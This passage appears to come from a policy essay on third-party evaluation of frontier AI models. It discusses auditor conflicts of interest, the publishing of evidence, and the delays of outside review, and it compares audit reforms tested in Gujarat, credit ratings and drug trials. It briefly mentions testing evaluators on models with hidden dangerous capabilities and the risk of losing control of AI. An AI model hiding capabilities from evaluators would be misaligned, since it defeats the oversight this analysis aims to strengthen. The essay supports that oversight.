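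Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they would gain from demand for audits. Their proposal may still be right, and they argue for rules that would constrain their employers.

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits. But an auditor normally checks a company against an agreed standard, and OpenAI told NPR in November that no such standard yet existed for embedded evaluations. An "auditor of auditors" would have to help develop a standard before it could fairly penalize anyone for not meeting it.

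### Publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, says the discussion of audits has started in the wrong place. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should instead investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

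If evaluators published their methods and evidence along with their verdicts, readers could judge the evaluator as well as the developer. Other scientists could tell a careful investigation from a superficial one and see which evaluators are competent, so a developer would gain less by choosing a friendly evaluator. In the effort model, missing a dangerous capability would then hurt the evaluator more, without any change in who selects or pays it.

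Cotra gives two other reasons. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, whose details are hard to share privately because of legal and social barriers. Outside scientists could help set standards, and they would probably make different trade-offs between safety and speed because they gain less from rapid progress.

The approach still requires readers to trust that the evaluator is not lying about what it saw. Evaluators also lack the time to document everything. Cotra acknowledges that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

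Redactions limit what readers can check even more, as in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much they are missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that depended on the redacted evidence.

Dangerous capability evaluations would often be hard to publish in full, because nobody should publish the transcripts that best show whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Evaluators can publish the scores for every set-up, the hours of work and the number of rechecks without revealing how to make a weapon. They could show the rest to a second evaluator that the developer did not choose, as McCaslin and colleagues suggested for sensitive details.

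Publication would help less against a shallow search than against a biased reading of the results, because outsiders cannot learn the result of a test that nobody ran.

### What separation costs

Developers' own staff usually know their models best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can add specialised expertise and fresh perspectives, but argues that they do not replace internal safety work. Apollo Research says that developers have far more context on their own training runs than outsiders could build up. It adds that outside evaluators can develop specialised expertise that would not be worthwhile for each developer to build, because they can apply it at several companies.

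The effort model can show how much this knowledge matters. In the earlier example, an internal team stopped after 7 days with a sensitivity of 50%. Suppose an outside team has no bias but works half as efficiently, with λ at 0.05 per day. It would reach 39% in 10 days, less than the biased team's 50%. It would catch up after 14 days and reach 63% after 20. A developer that gives outsiders a short visit and poor tools can therefore get a weaker search than its own team would have done, even though people trust the result more.

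Using both teams is better than using either alone. If their misses were independent, 7 days of internal work and 10 days of outside work would together find 70% of dangerous capabilities. The figure would be lower if both teams overlooked the same tools, or if the internal staff relaxed because they expected the outsiders to catch whatever they missed.

Outside review also takes longer. METR took nine weeks to review the Opus 4.6 rule-out, while Anthropic was announcing a new frontier model every few months. A compulsory review before each release would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. But the delay would be the same whatever the evaluator found, so it would give nobody a reason to prefer a low score. The developer would still want the shortest possible review, so someone else should set the minimum length.

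Outside evaluators may also be biased, but towards alarm rather than reassurance, because a frightening result may bring them donations and attention. METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against this, since METR twice agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR is only one evaluator, and exaggerating the risk could have damaged its reputation.

The best protection is to reward evaluators for accuracy both when a dangerous capability is present and when it is absent. A central body could give evaluators a mixture of models, some with a hidden capability and some without, and assign more work to those who classified them correctly. An evaluator who flagged every model would then score as badly as one who flagged none.

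### Evidence from other fields

No one has measured whether any of these reforms makes AI evaluators find more dangerous capabilities. Other fields have tested some of them.

| Reform | Evidence from elsewhere | Main doubt for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, higher fees and random rechecks, together | A randomised trial in Gujarat cut false reports of compliance by about 80% | The trial could not separate the parts, and AI has few qualified evaluators |
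| Changing only who pays | S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers | Issuers may also have supplied better information, and advisers on a flat fee still favoured their clients |
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | In experiments, disclosure sometimes made advice worse, but helped when investors could punish a biased adviser | Few readers of an AI report can penalise its evaluator |
| Rotating evaluators | Gujarat had a three-year limit, and 29% of readings were still false | New evaluators may be worse at elicitation |
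| Compulsory publication of results | Trial registers gave complete counts of serious harms far more often than journal articles did | A form cannot reveal a test that nobody ran |
| An outside committee that can recommend stopping | Merck withdrew rofecoxib after such a committee intervened | Single cases do not show how often committees succeed |
| Access to the original records | Reanalysis of Study 329 reversed its main conclusions | Some AI records are too dangerous to publish |

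The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, and it concerns the reform that AI companies have adopted least. OpenAI chose all four of its embedded evaluators and approves Transluce's staff. Most of the recent changes have widened access or limited what a developer can redact. These changes may well help, but auditors in Gujarat could already enter the plants and take their own measurements, and many still filed false reports.

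The Gujarat, credit rating and clinical trial studies offer no comparable test of embedding, cooling-off periods, the removal of vetoes or an "auditor of auditors". Researchers could test the veto first, because contracts already vary in whether they include one. A funder could commission a dozen evaluations of models with known hidden capabilities and randomly give half the evaluators a contract that lets the developer block publication. A dozen evaluations would be too few to measure the difference in detection rates, but the drafts would show whether evaluators who faced a veto wrote more cautiously about the same results.
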